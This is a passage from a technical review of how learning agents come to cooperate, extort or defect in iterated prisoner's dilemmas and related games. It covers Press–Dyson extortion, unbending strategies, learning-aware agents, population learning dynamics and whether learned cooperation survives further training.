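| always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A learner that starts by always defecting and adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff will therefore begin to cooperate. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortioner with χ = 5. They tried ten different assumptions about how easily the learner could change each part of its strategy, and it always ended up cooperating fully. They did not prove that this always happens. There is also a limit to how much X can demand, because as χ grows, Y's best payoff falls towards 1 and Y has less reason to cooperate.

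This works only if X keeps its strategy fixed. Once Y always cooperates, X could earn 5 a round by always defecting, but Y would then learn to defect and both would go back to earning 1. Press and Dyson advise an extortioner facing a simple learner to set its strategy and then leave it alone.

Y has a reason to resist if it thinks X might change strategy. When Y refuses to cooperate fully, Y loses a little and X loses three times as much, which might persuade X to lower its demand. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) found that people did resist. The extortionate programs outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than generous programs did. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result for long games in which people knew they were playing a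 computer. The two findings are compatible if people resist mainly to change the other player's behaviour, since they may see little point in trying to influence a program.

#### When extortioners meet

When two extortioners play each other, both get a surplus of zero. If χ is 3, each must have three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if neither has any. They end up in mutual defection and stay there, because neither cooperates after both have defected. Their strategies are fixed, so neither can change this, but if one began to cooperate after every round of mutual defection and changed nothing else, its average payoff would rise from 1 to about 1.66, and the other's to about 2.98.

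Extortioners that succeed in a population spread and then meet each other more often. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, extortioners were never the most common strategy, but they could still help cooperation to start. In a population of permanent defectors, they do as well as the defectors, so they can drift into it. Win-stay, lose-shift then replaced them if the population was large enough.

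#### Unbending strategies

In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reversed the roles by fixing Y's strategy and letting X adjust its extortion factor to earn as much as it can. They call Y's strategy "unbending" if X earns less the more it demands. In one of their examples, Y is a generous player that accepts losing twice as much as X, relative to the payoff of 3 that each would get from mutual cooperation. If X averages 2.5, Y averages 2.

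| Extortion factor χ | X earns from ALLC | ALLC earns | X earns from the generous player | The generous player earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

An adaptive extortioner raises its demands against ALLC but lowers them against the generous player, until χ is close to 1 and the two share equally. Although the generous player never outscores the extortioner, it ensures that the extortioner scores less by extorting than by playing fairly.

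Holding firm has a cost. Against an extortioner that stays at χ = 3, the generous player earns 1.40, while giving in would earn 1.91. A learner that followed its own payoff would therefore give in, and only a player that does not adapt can teach the extortioner to be fair. In both cases, the player that stays fixed sets the terms. (Hilbe and colleagues found a similar advantage for whichever of two populations adapts more slowly.)

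Chen and Fu also let X learn any reactive strategy in a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1. Some unbending partners led X to full cooperation from every starting point. With others, X ended up always defecting from some starting points. An unbending strategy thus guarantees that X does not benefit from extortion, but not that X will learn to cooperate.

A strategy can retaliate without being unbending. Win-stay, lose-shift retaliates, but it is unbending only in games where the two players' combined payoff is lower when one defects against a cooperator than when both defect. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't meet that condition. PSO Gambler, a strategy found by machine optimisation, is unbending with these payoffs. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never after exploiting its partner, and about half the time after its partner has exploited it. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation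 and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) studied it in structured populations with ALLC players and extortioners. It made cooperation much more resilient, and its own share of the population hardly changed when the extortioners demanded more.

### Training in mixed company

Press and Dyson derived extortion algebraically, but agents can also discover it by learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds of learner in a repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. A naive learner improves its strategy as if its partner's would stay the same. A learning-aware agent plays a long series of games during which its partner keeps learning. Its training counts rewards from the whole series, so it can discover that its actions in one game change how its partner plays in the next.

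Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even if they started out always defecting. When Meulemans and colleagues then trained two of these extortioners further against each other, both became cooperative. Two fixed extortioners would have stayed in mutual defection. Learners can escape it because each extortioner's strategy rewards the other for cooperating more, and the other can learn to do so.

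Meulemans and colleagues then trained whole groups. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. The mixed groups succeeded because naive learners changed their strategies during a series of games, while learning-aware agents could observe the changes. An agent that always defected could learn from these changes that playing more cooperatively would bring cooperation in return. Learning-aware agents change their strategies only after a whole series, so without naive learners, no agent could observe how its behaviour affected another's learning.

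In the mixed groups, learning-aware agents therefore got higher rewards from extorting naive learners than from simply defecting against them, and higher rewards from cooperating with each other than from extorting each other. They cooperated with one another but kept extorting the naive learners.

An older method seems at first to contradict this account. LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", can produce cooperation between two learning-aware agents with no naive learner present. But each LOLA agent imagines its partner taking some naive learning steps from its current strategy, so it practises against naive learners in its calculations. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA led to cooperation if the agents imagined only a few steps. If they imagined many, the imagined partner no longer resembled the real one, and both agents became extortioners and earned little.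 A new naive learner trained against one of these agents gave in to it, which supports the explanation. (The probing agents that Anastassacos and Musolesi designed, which hold practice games to see how a partner changes over five updates, also cooperated with each other if they gave enough weight to the later updates.)

The results also held for neural networks that had to learn from experience which kind of agent they faced, and in a two-player version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game from Melting Pot. Learning-aware agents that had trained with a mix of agents shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by other methods, and attacked each other less. Learning-aware agents that had trained only with naive learners got those learners to do more of the cleaning. Even under this extortion, the naive learners earned more than they did with partners trained by other methods.

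#### Replacing the naive learners

Weis and colleagues obtained similar results in 2026 without separating naive learners from learning-aware ones. Their sequence models played for the same payoffs. Each model played half its games against another learning model and half against fixed strategies that remembered only the last round. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities picked at random, one for the opening move and one for each outcome of the previous round. Models trained on this mixture came to cooperate with each other under two training methods.

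To find out why, Weis and colleagues studied the parts of the process separately. They first trained a model only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to find the best response to each opponent during a game, as described earlier, so it could serve as a naive learner.

Next they froze this model and trained a new one against it, much as Courthoud did with pricing agents. The new model learned to extort the old one by exploiting the frozen model's readiness to adapt. With one training method it earned about 0.9 a round, slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation, and with the other about 1.25.

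Finally, two of the extortionate models played each other and continued training. Each model's attempts at extortion made the other more cooperative during the game, and the training updates then reinforced the change. In runs with the method that had earned 1.25, the models moved towards cooperation at first, but training was unstable and some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the original set-up in two variations, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, each model was told at the start of a game which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner. In the other, the models trained only against another learner.

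The variation with labelled opponents is more informative because the models still played half their games against fixed strategies. If those strategies had promoted cooperation simply by rewarding it, as TFT did for the Q-learners, the models should have cooperated despite the labels. Random strategies also rarely reward cooperation. With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperating with a reactive partner raises a player's payoff only if r is above one half, which happens one time in eight when p and q are picked at random. The fixed strategies seem to have mattered because they were varied and unlabelled, so the models had to keep adapting during each game. A model that is told which opponent it faces can learn a separate reply to each fixed strategy and another for learners. It then doesn't need to adjust during the game, and its partner gains nothing by trying to influence it.

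The variation without fixed strategies is harder to interpret because, for one of the two training methods, Weis and colleagues also had to change the data the models trained on before they began to play. They replaced games between fixed strategies with random moves. Either change could have contributed to the defection.

#### Exploitable and cooperative

A retraining test would count the first-stage model as a failure because a new model learned to extort it. But the same weakness also led to the cooperation. A model that adapts to its partner gives the partner a reason to influence it, and when both adapt, each pushes the other to cooperate. Stopping the models from adapting during a game, so that they can't be influenced, could therefore remove the reason they cooperated.

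The finished cooperators were not necessarily easy to exploit. Weis and colleagues trained their exploiter against a model that had met only fixed strategies, whereas the finished cooperators had also spent half their games with learners that were trying to extort them. That experience may have taught them to resist exploitation. To test this, an experimenter would have to freeze a finished cooperator and train a new exploiter against it.

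Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale up to foundation models, which already adapt to what they read and train on varied material. Their evidence comes from small networks in a two-player game of 100 rounds, where every response to a model's behaviour comes from its only partner. In a larger group, a model that tried to influence one member would also affect the others, and it might not be able to identify which of them had responded. The pressure that turned two extortioners into cooperators could be much weaker there.

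## Can self-interested learners sustain cooperation?

Tit-for-tat (TFT) agents can teach learners to cooperate partly because their strategy never changes. But in many groups every member is learning, so each agent's partners change while it adapts to them. Whether cooperation can last in such a group depends on which behavior the agents' current strategies reward and for how long.

### When cooperating pays

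Each time a learner cooperates with a partner that plays a reactive strategy (p, q), it gains br − c on average, where r = p − q as before. By always defecting, it would earn bq a round. If it cooperates in a share x of the rounds of a long donation game, then

learner's payoff = bq + (br − c)x

The learner can change only x, so it gains by cooperating more if r is greater than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. A partner at (1, 0.5) has r = 0.5, which makes the learner's payoff 1.5 + 0.5x, so it earns 1.5 by always defecting and 2 by always cooperating. With a partner that always cooperates (ALLC), r is 0 and the payoff is 3 − x, so the learner earns most by always defecting. A self-interested learner would therefore learn to cooperate with the first partner and defect against the second, although a learner that always cooperated could not tell them apart, because both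 would always cooperate with it.

A learner that plays a reactive strategy itself has two numbers to adjust. Its payoff gradient specifies how much its payoff would change if it raised each number slightly. Let the subscript 1 mark the learner and 2 its partner, and let y be the share of rounds in which the partner cooperates. The formulas that Wolfe and Plotkin derive for the gradient then simplify to

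effect of raising p₁ = (br₂ − c) × y ÷ (1 − r₁r₂)

effect of raising q₁ = (br₂ − c) × (1 − y) ÷ (1 − r₁r₂)

Both effects have the same sign, which depends only on the partner's degree of reciprocity. They differ in size because a learner uses p₁ only after its partner cooperates and q₁ only after its partner defects. Among defectors, a learner therefore soon stops forgiving but hardly changes p₁. The divisor makes both effects larger when both players reciprocate strongly, because one act of cooperation then leads to many more.

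Reciprocators reward forgiveness as well as cooperation, and this can weaken them. Suppose two learners both play (1, 0.2) with b = 3 and c = 1, and occasionally make mistakes. Each has r = 0.8, so each gains by forgiving more of the other's mistakes. Their forgiveness rises until q is about two thirds. At that point r is one third, and neither gains by forgiving more. If q rose any further, each would gain by defecting. Selfish learning therefore pushes a pair of reciprocators to the limit of what they can safely forgive.

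### Two learners in a fixed pair

Most selfish learners never reach mutual cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each learner started with a random "memory-one" strategy, which responds to both players' last moves. It then tried small random changes and kept those that raised its own payoff. About 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection. Pairs that began with both players always defecting (ALLD) never left mutual defection.

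The results changed when one of the two selfish learners was replaced by one that used "fairness-mediated team learning". More than 99% of these pairs reached an efficient outcome, even though the other learner was still selfish. This is the rule described earlier, which aims for a higher total payoff when the players' payoffs are close and for a smaller gap when they are not. The chance that the learner aims for a higher total at any step is

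ω = exp(−(payoff gap)² ÷ 2σ²)

where σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, the value used for this game, the learner always aims for a higher total when payoffs are equal. It does so 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1, and only 1% of the time when the gap is 0.3.

This combination can lead a pair out of mutual defection. At first both players earn nothing, so there is no gap between their payoffs, and the learner accepts changes that make it cooperate occasionally. Its selfish partner benefits, which opens a gap, and the learner then accepts changes that reduce its losses. It ends up cooperating conditionally, and once its strategy makes cooperation profitable for the partner, the partner learns to cooperate out of self-interest.

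Neither aim is enough by itself. Learners that optimized only the total payoff usually ended up cooperating unconditionally while their partners defected, and those that optimized only fairness got equal but often low payoffs. The rule does much worse in prisoner's dilemmas where a lone cooperator lowers the players' total payoff, because the learner then has no incentive to start cooperating. In one such game, only 20% of pairs using the rule reached an efficient outcome, compared with 3% of selfish pairs.

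#### Selection between learning rules

Selection can favour the fairness rule even though a selfish learner always earned at least as much as a partner using it, because selection compares average earnings across a population. When nearly everyone is selfish, selfish learners mostly meet each other and eventually earn close to nothing, while a rare learner using the fairness rule eventually earns close to 1 with the same partners.

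This advantage takes time to appear because the fairness rule requires a sacrifice at first. McAvoy and colleagues varied how many learning steps each pair completed before selection acted on their payoffs. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning always won. With a few more, whichever rule was already common enough tended to win. After about 60 steps, the fairness rule spread even if only one player in a thousand had started with it. Selection favours the fairness rule only if learning rules change slowly enough for players to experience their long-term effects.

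There is also some evidence that people do not learn purely selfishly. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in which people played 60 rounds against extortionate or generous programs. In the two strongest versions, which had only 28 participants between them, cooperating brought people the same financial return with either program, so selfish learners should have cooperated equally with both. People cooperated in 31% of the first three rounds with each program. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program and 33% with the extortionate one. A concern for fairness would explain the difference, but so would an attempt to make the extortioner lower its demands.

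### Many learners with changing partners

Learners that optimize only their own payoff can do much better in a large population than in pairs. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 learners that followed their own payoff gradients, all with the same learning rate, which determines how far a learner moves along its gradient at each step. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in Axelrod's tournaments.

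When each learner kept the same partner throughout, the average payoff fell close to 1, the payoff for mutual defection. When the learners changed partners at random before every step, the average fell at first but later rose to 3 as they all learned to cooperate. The learners had no concern for fairness and did not try to influence their partners' learning.

To see how this happened, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin tracked the distribution of reactive strategies in an infinitely large population. Most learners moved towards ALLD at first, because most of the random strategies they met did not reward cooperation, but some stayed near TFT. Once defection was common, these reciprocators gained by cooperating and forgiving more, and their strategies gave the defectors a reason to cooperate too. A reciprocator in a population also meets other reciprocators, whereas one in a fixed pair with a defector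 has nobody else to cooperate with.

The starting strategies have to be varied enough to include some reciprocators, since a population made up entirely of ALLD players would never change. Having many cooperators is not enough either. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin point out that two selfish learners that both start as ALLC end up defecting, while two that start as TFT keep cooperating, even though both pairs cooperate in every round at first.

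Changing partners does not help in every game. In a game like Bach or Stravinsky, fixed pairs earned close to the highest possible average payoff, but changing pairs did not. A fixed pair can settle on which of them gives way, while a learner that keeps meeting new partners cannot rely on such an arrangement.

### Learners that adapt at different speeds

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners that each played the whole population before all updating their strategies at once. Cooperation depended on whether the learners adapted at different speeds. When all had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting (ALLD). When their rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population moved close to generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) and earned nearly as much as possible.

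The learners used reactive strategies with b = 1 and c = 0.5, so cooperation was profitable only with partners whose r was above 0.5. The values of p and q started at random and stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, which is equivalent to a small rate of mistakes.

#### How forgiveness disappears

Only about one player in eight starts with r above one half, so cooperating with the average player is a losing strategy. At the start, every learner can therefore raise its payoff by reducing both p and q. Fast learners soon stop forgiving defection. Given the same gradient, a learner with a learning rate of 0.01 moves one twentieth as far at each step as one with a rate of 0.2, so it keeps most of its original strategy during this period.

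By the time the slow learners' forgiveness (q) falls, most of the others are defecting, so the slow learners rarely use p and it hardly changes. If everyone else played ALLD, a learner with a rate of 0.01 would take about 160 steps to reduce q from 0.8 to the minimum, while p would fall by less than 0.001. Slow learners that started with a high p can therefore become unforgiving but remain ready to return cooperation. With equal learning rates, no player lags behind in this way, and the highest values of p fall further.

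#### Why a few strong reciprocators matter

Both populations reach a state where nobody forgives and players differ only in p. The population with equal rates has the higher average p at this point, but it will end in defection. The population with varied rates contains more ALLD players, but its most reciprocal members have a higher p than anyone in the other population.

Strong reciprocators can reinforce one another's cooperation even when heavily outnumbered. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, when a player with r = 0.9 meets another like it, the partner pushes the player's p upward about 42 times as strongly as an ALLD partner would push it down. For a player at ALLD, the same ratio is only about 1.5, so defectors need to meet many reciprocators before they gain by changing.

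The variation in learning rates mattered mainly before this point. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave the varied population equal, low learning rates from this stage onward, it still reached cooperation. When they gave the equal-rate population varied rates, it still ended in ALLD. They also proved conditions under which an unforgiving population must end in ALLD, and the equal-rate population met these by step 1,900. They have no comparable proof for the full path to cooperation, which they showed only in simulation.

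#### How forgiveness returns

As players' p rises, more of them reward cooperation, and forgiveness becomes profitable again. By step 5,800, every player in the varied population had the highest possible p, and average forgiveness was 0.41 and still rising towards 0.5, the value at which r equals c/b.

When average forgiveness approached 0.5, some very forgiving players found they could profit by defecting. Most of the others then became less forgiving, which removed the profit, and all but one of the defecting players returned to full reciprocity. The remaining player still had a p of about 0.68 at step 25,000. Wolfe and Plotkin continued the simulation with a sample of 125 players for another ten billion updates, and the sample kept moving closer to GTFT. This suggests that the population would eventually settle, unlike the imitating populations that cycle between cooperation and defection.

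Variation in learning rates did not always produce cooperation. Cooperation was more common in games where the benefit was large compared with the cost. At some intermediate benefit-to-cost ratios it appeared only if learning rates varied enough, and at some low ratios no amount of variation was enough. Populations of 1,000 behaved predictably, but populations of ten with the same settings could end up cooperating or not. A group that small may contain no slow learner that starts with a high p.

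### Recovery from a disturbance

Once a population reaches generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), each player's degree of reciprocity is exactly c/b, the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other player, so a player gets the same payoff from the others whatever it does. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of this population would gain nothing by defecting. But if the players became even slightly more forgiving, the agent would gain by defecting. If the players keep learning, cooperation can last only if they correct such changes.

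Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by raising the forgiveness of all 250 players in a GTFT population by one millionth. With equal learning rates, forgiveness collapsed and the population moved toward ALLD. They proved that such a population could never return to GTFT after a change of this kind. With varied learning rates, the population also moved away from GTFT at first, but later returned.

In a broader test, they disturbed 500 populations with equal rates and 500 with varied rates. They chose between 1% and 100% of the 250 players in each population and moved each chosen player's strategy a random distance of up to 0.01 in a random direction. All the players returned to the highest possible p in every population with varied rates, while none did in the populations with equal rates.

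This is strong evidence that varied rates help cooperation survive small, one-off disturbances, but weaker evidence about exploitation, because nobody kept adding defectors or trained an agent to exploit the population while it was recovering.

#### Slow learners and fixed teachers

Slow learners partly serve the same purpose that fixed tit-for-tat (TFT) agents did for Q-learners. They keep returning cooperation while others are learning to defect, so there are still agents worth cooperating with later. But nobody has to choose the slow learners' strategies or prevent them from learning, and they eventually adopt the same strategy as everyone else.

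Slow learners are also less reliable than TFT agents at teaching others to cooperate. A TFT agent always has r = 1, so its partner always does better by cooperating. Slow learners become more forgiving as cooperation spreads, until they reward cooperation no more than defection. They also have to start with a high p, because slow learning can only preserve reciprocity, not create it.

Slow learning can also lower a player's payoff. A player that still forgives 80% of defections when everyone else plays ALLD loses 0.4 a round in this game, while a fast learner has already reduced its losses. Wolfe and Plotkin kept each player's learning rate fixed for life, so this loss did not make slow learners any rarer. If players could copy the learning rates of those who earned more, slow learning might disappear during the collapse, before the population had benefited from it. The fairness rule was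 also at risk of disappearing too early when selection acted after only a few learning steps.

### Learning in an evolving population

Tanabe and Masuda (2011), in *Evolution of Cooperation Facilitated by Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Aspiration Levels*, allowed selection to act on learning rates, although their players learned in a different way. Each player has an aspiration level, the payoff it regards as good enough. It tends to repeat its last move if the payoff met this level and to switch if it did not. After each round, the aspiration level moves towards the payoff just received:

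new aspiration = (1 − h) × old aspiration + h × payoff

Here h is the learning rate, and a player with h = 0 never changes its aspiration level. Players inherit their starting aspiration level and h, with small mutations, but not what they learn during their lives.

Each player got 4 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and a lone cooperator got 0. A player with an aspiration between 2 and 4 therefore plays win-stay, lose-shift. It is satisfied with mutual cooperation but not with mutual defection.

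The simulations began with 500 players that did not learn, opened every game by defecting and were satisfied with any payoff. Without learning, this population would be unlikely to reach cooperation. The players' aspirations could rise to about 2, but a player with a slightly higher aspiration would be dissatisfied with mutual defection and keep trying to cooperate with players that were content to defect. It would earn less than they did, so selection would remove it.

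Learners can escape mutual defection, but only if they occasionally make mistakes. The table shows two learners with h = 0.1 that have defected for so long that their aspirations have settled just below 2. In round 1, B cooperates by mistake.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's aspiration afterwards | B's aspiration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects | cooperates by mistake | 2.30 | 1.80 |
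| 2 | defects | defects | 2.27 | 1.82 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| 4 | defects | defects | 2.04 | 2.12 |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | 2.23 | 2.31 |

The mistake gives A an unexpected 5, which raises its aspiration enough that mutual defection no longer satisfies it. A tries cooperating in round 3, which gives B a 5. Both players are then dissatisfied with mutual defection, so they switch to cooperation and keep cooperating. With these payoffs, the process works only if h is below about 0.18. If the players learn faster than that, A's aspiration falls back to 2 or lower after its failed attempt to cooperate.

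In the evolutionary simulations, selection first favoured learning because learners could start cooperating with one another. A lone learner among players that never learned would not have had this advantage. Starting aspirations then rose slowly until some players were born with aspirations above 2. These players cooperated from the second round without learning first, and they took over the population. The average learning rate then fell. Biologists call this sequence, in which learning leads a population to a behaviour that later becomes innate, the Baldwin effect.

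Cooperation evolved in most of the settings Tanabe and Masuda tested, though they ran each setting only five times. It evolved more slowly when players made mistakes in 5% of moves instead of 2%, and their analysis suggests that it would not be stable at 10%. They let only two inherited numbers mutate, so their results do not show that the final population could resist the much wider range of mutants that García and van Veelen studied.

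### Why selfish learners sometimes fail

The gradient-learning results seem to conflict, because equal learning rates led to cooperation in one large population and to defection in another. The table lists these results alongside those for fixed pairs. All the learners in the table are selfish.

| Study | Partners | Learning rates | Source of randomness during learning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
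| McAvoy and colleagues | one fixed partner | equal | random changes to try out | about 6% of pairs cooperate |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | one fixed partner | equal | noise in each update | about 1% of pairs cooperate |
| McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin | a new partner at each step | equal | who meets whom | everyone cooperates |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | everyone at once | equal | none | everyone defects |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | everyone at once | equal | noise in each update | close to GTFT |
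| Wolfe and Plotkin | everyone at once | varied | none | close to GTFT |

Most of the pattern makes sense if cooperation depends on some strong reciprocators remaining, or reappearing, after most players have turned to defection. A fixed pair seldom consists of two strong reciprocators. A large population usually starts with many, but they can all weaken if everyone learns at the same speed. If learning speeds vary, some remain strong. Noise can also preserve some, and it can introduce strategies that nobody was playing.

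It is less clear why the learners that McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin studied cooperated with equal rates. Chance differences in whom each learner met could have acted as noise. But the researchers also found cooperation when they calculated the outcome for an infinitely large population, where such differences average out, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

Another possible reason is that the two models treat players already at ALLD differently. Suppose such a player meets nine defectors and one strong reciprocator. If it updates after each meeting, the defectors cannot push its p and q below zero, but the reciprocator can raise them, at least until the next meeting with a defector. If it averages all ten meetings before updating, the defectors can cancel out the reciprocator's influence, and the player stays at ALLD. Updating after each meeting could therefore sustain a little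 cooperation.

The models also differ in their payoffs and starting strategies. The starting strategies probably matter less, because McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin got similar results when they drew each starting probability evenly from the whole range, as Wolfe and Plotkin did. The payoffs may matter more, since cooperation became more common in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations as the benefit rose relative to the cost. Most of McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's simulations used memory-one strategies, which include win-stay, lose-shift and extortion, while Wolfe and Plotkin allowed only reactive strategies. Wolfe and Plotkin suggest that extortionate strategies in particular could change what happens once everyone has stopped forgiving, so varied learning rates may not be enough to sustain cooperation when players can learn to extort.

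## Does learned cooperation survive further training?

Wolfe and Plotkin's populations with varied learning rates recovered from small disturbances, but each learner had only two numbers to adjust and used its exact payoff gradient. Training a neural network adjusts thousands of numbers at once, using noisy estimates of the gradient, and an update that improves one behavior can make another worse. Agents built on such networks can stop cooperating even when the game rewards cooperation as much as before.

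### Discovery and maintenance

Most experiments test whether untrained agents learn to cooperate (discovery). Hao and colleagues instead test whether cooperation lasts through further training (maintenance). Discovery and maintenance can fail for different reasons. Untrained agents may never try the right actions, or may settle on another equilibrium, but neither explains why agents that already cooperate would stop.

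A test at the end of training covers only the last version of each agent. Suppose two agents give cooperation probabilities of 51% and 99%, and each always takes its most probable action when tested. Both will cooperate in every test, but a tiny update could make the first agent defect every time.

A rise in cooperation during training doesn't guarantee that it will last, either. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that cooperation rises at first among certain learners if their strategies vary enough and they learn slowly enough. But in the long run, the learners concentrate at both pure cooperation and pure defection.

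### Measuring how long cooperation lasts

Hao and colleagues measured how well agents maintain cooperation in two small games. In one of them, MinEx, two producers are each better at making a different good. In the version that favours cooperation most, a producer can make four units of its better good or one unit of the other, and 15% of what it sends its partner is lost. Each earns 1 by working alone and 1.84 if both specialise and swap half of what they make. A producer that keeps its whole output while its partner still shares earns about 2.61, but only until the partner stops sharing.

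The other game, CleanUp-lite, is a two-player version of Clean Up on a five-by-four grid. Its agents learned to imitate a cooperative script rather than discovering cooperation themselves. The trained agents passed 99.4% of their evaluations.

The procedure was the same in both games:

1. Load an identical cooperative policy into every run and confirm that it passes the cooperation test.
2. Continue training.
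3. At fixed intervals, switch learning off and test the current policy. The MinEx test checks that the producers specialise correctly, exchange fairly and earn enough. The CleanUp-lite test checks rewards, apples and pollution.
4. Record a loss of cooperation at the fifth failed test in a row, and keep training in case the agents recover.

Requiring five consecutive failures filters out brief lapses. In one CleanUp-lite condition, 18 of 20 runs failed at least one test, but only 11 failed five in a row.

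Hao and colleagues then drew survival curves, which show the share of runs that have not yet lost cooperation at each point in training. Statisticians call a run "censored" if it reaches the end without a loss, because they know only that cooperation lasted at least that long. The area under the curve is the average time that cooperation lasted within the test period. For example, if two of four runs lose cooperation after 50 and 150 updates and the other two reach the end at 200, the average is 150 updates. If the first two had failed after 10 and 20 updates instead, the average would be 107.5, even though half the runs would still have survived.

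A flat survival curve does not prove that cooperation is permanent. If none of 20 runs loses cooperation, the true chance of a loss in the same period could still be as high as about 14%, and the runs don't show what happens after that.

### How a critic can interfere with an actor

Many learning agents have two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. The two parts often share the network's early layers, which turn raw observations into useful features.

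When the critic makes a bad prediction, training adjusts the network to improve the prediction, and this adjustment (the value gradient) can change the layers the critic shares with the actor. The actor then receives different features and may choose a different action, even if nothing has made cooperation less attractive.

Hao and colleagues compared three arrangements to isolate this effect:

- *Shared*: value gradients can change the layers that the actor uses.
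- *Blocked*: the critic still learns and makes predictions from the same layers, but its gradients cannot change them.
- *No critic*: the actor learns from the total reward in each completed episode.

The first two start with the same actor and critic, so comparing them shows what happens when value gradients reach the shared layers. The agents without a critic also estimate rewards differently, so comparisons with them are less exact.

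### The same game with larger rewards

Hao and colleagues multiplied every reward by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 during training to make the critic's influence stronger or weaker without changing the game. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy earns more, so every best response and Nash equilibrium stays the same. In the donation game, for example, the threshold c/b is one third whether b = 3 and c = 1 or b = 12 and c = 4.

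Scaling the rewards can change the learning process, however. If the critic predicts a reward of 2 and the agent gets 2.5, the error is 0.5. With all rewards four times as large, the critic predicts 8, the agent gets 10, and the error is 2. The correction to the network grows with the error. The actor's own correction barely changes, because its training first converts results to a standard scale.

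In one update that Hao and colleagues examined, the critic's gradient on the shared layers was 12 times as large as the actor's with normal rewards and 56 times as large with rewards multiplied by four.

### When cooperation was lost

The table shows how many runs lost cooperation. Each MinEx entry covers 60 runs and each CleanUp-lite entry covers 20.

| Rewards multiplied by | MinEx, shared | MinEx, blocked | MinEx, no critic | CleanUp-lite, shared | CleanUp-lite, blocked | CleanUp-lite, no critic |
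|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the shared MinEx runs lost cooperation even with normal rewards. With the largest rewards, all of them lost it, on average about 43% of the way through the test period. Weak incentives do not explain the losses, because across all five reward levels the shared agents lost cooperation more often in the version of MinEx with the strongest incentive to cooperate (60 of 100 runs) than in the version where the incentive was barely sufficient (45 of 100).

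Blocking value gradients prevented nearly all losses of cooperation in these two experiments, which is strong evidence that the gradients caused most of those losses. The CleanUp-lite result also held for four slightly altered copies of the starting policy. With the largest rewards, 19 of 25 shared runs lost cooperation and none of the others did.

The pattern disappeared when Hao and colleagues swapped the optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the network. They had first used Adam in MinEx and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in CleanUp-lite. SGD changes each number in the network in proportion to its gradient, while Adam adjusts the size of each change according to that number's recent gradients. After the swap, no MinEx run lost cooperation, but every CleanUp-lite run did, including those without a critic.

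Adam often makes much larger changes than SGD when gradients are small, so the MinEx agents may have kept cooperating under SGD partly because they changed less. The CleanUp-lite agents may have learned to free-ride. Hao and colleagues calculated that only MinEx could make cooperation worthwhile for each agent. Blocking value gradients therefore removes one cause of lost cooperation but does not reliably preserve cooperation.

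### How far the small games reach

These experiments used pairs of agents, small networks and one main starting policy per game. They are enough to show that unchanged incentives do not guarantee lasting cooperation, since this takes only one counterexample. They do not indicate how often larger systems would lose cooperation, and changing the optimiser showed that the rates carry over poorly even between two small games.

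There is evidence that the underlying problem is wider. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) studied single agents trained with PPO, a popular training method, on Atari games and simulated robots. The agents' internal features deteriorated during training, which was connected with collapses in performance. PPO limits how far each update should change an agent's behaviour, but this limit became less effective as the features deteriorated.

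Larger teams may have more trouble retaining learned cooperation. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) trained teams on one kitchen after another in Overcooked, a game in which players cook and deliver soup together. It measured forgetting as the average share of performance lost on earlier kitchens, with early losses counting more. In medium-sized kitchens, forgetting was 6% for teams of two, 82% for teams of four and 69% for teams of five. The teams lost coordination even though all their players received the same reward and so had no incentive to cheat.

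### Replacing an old way of cooperating

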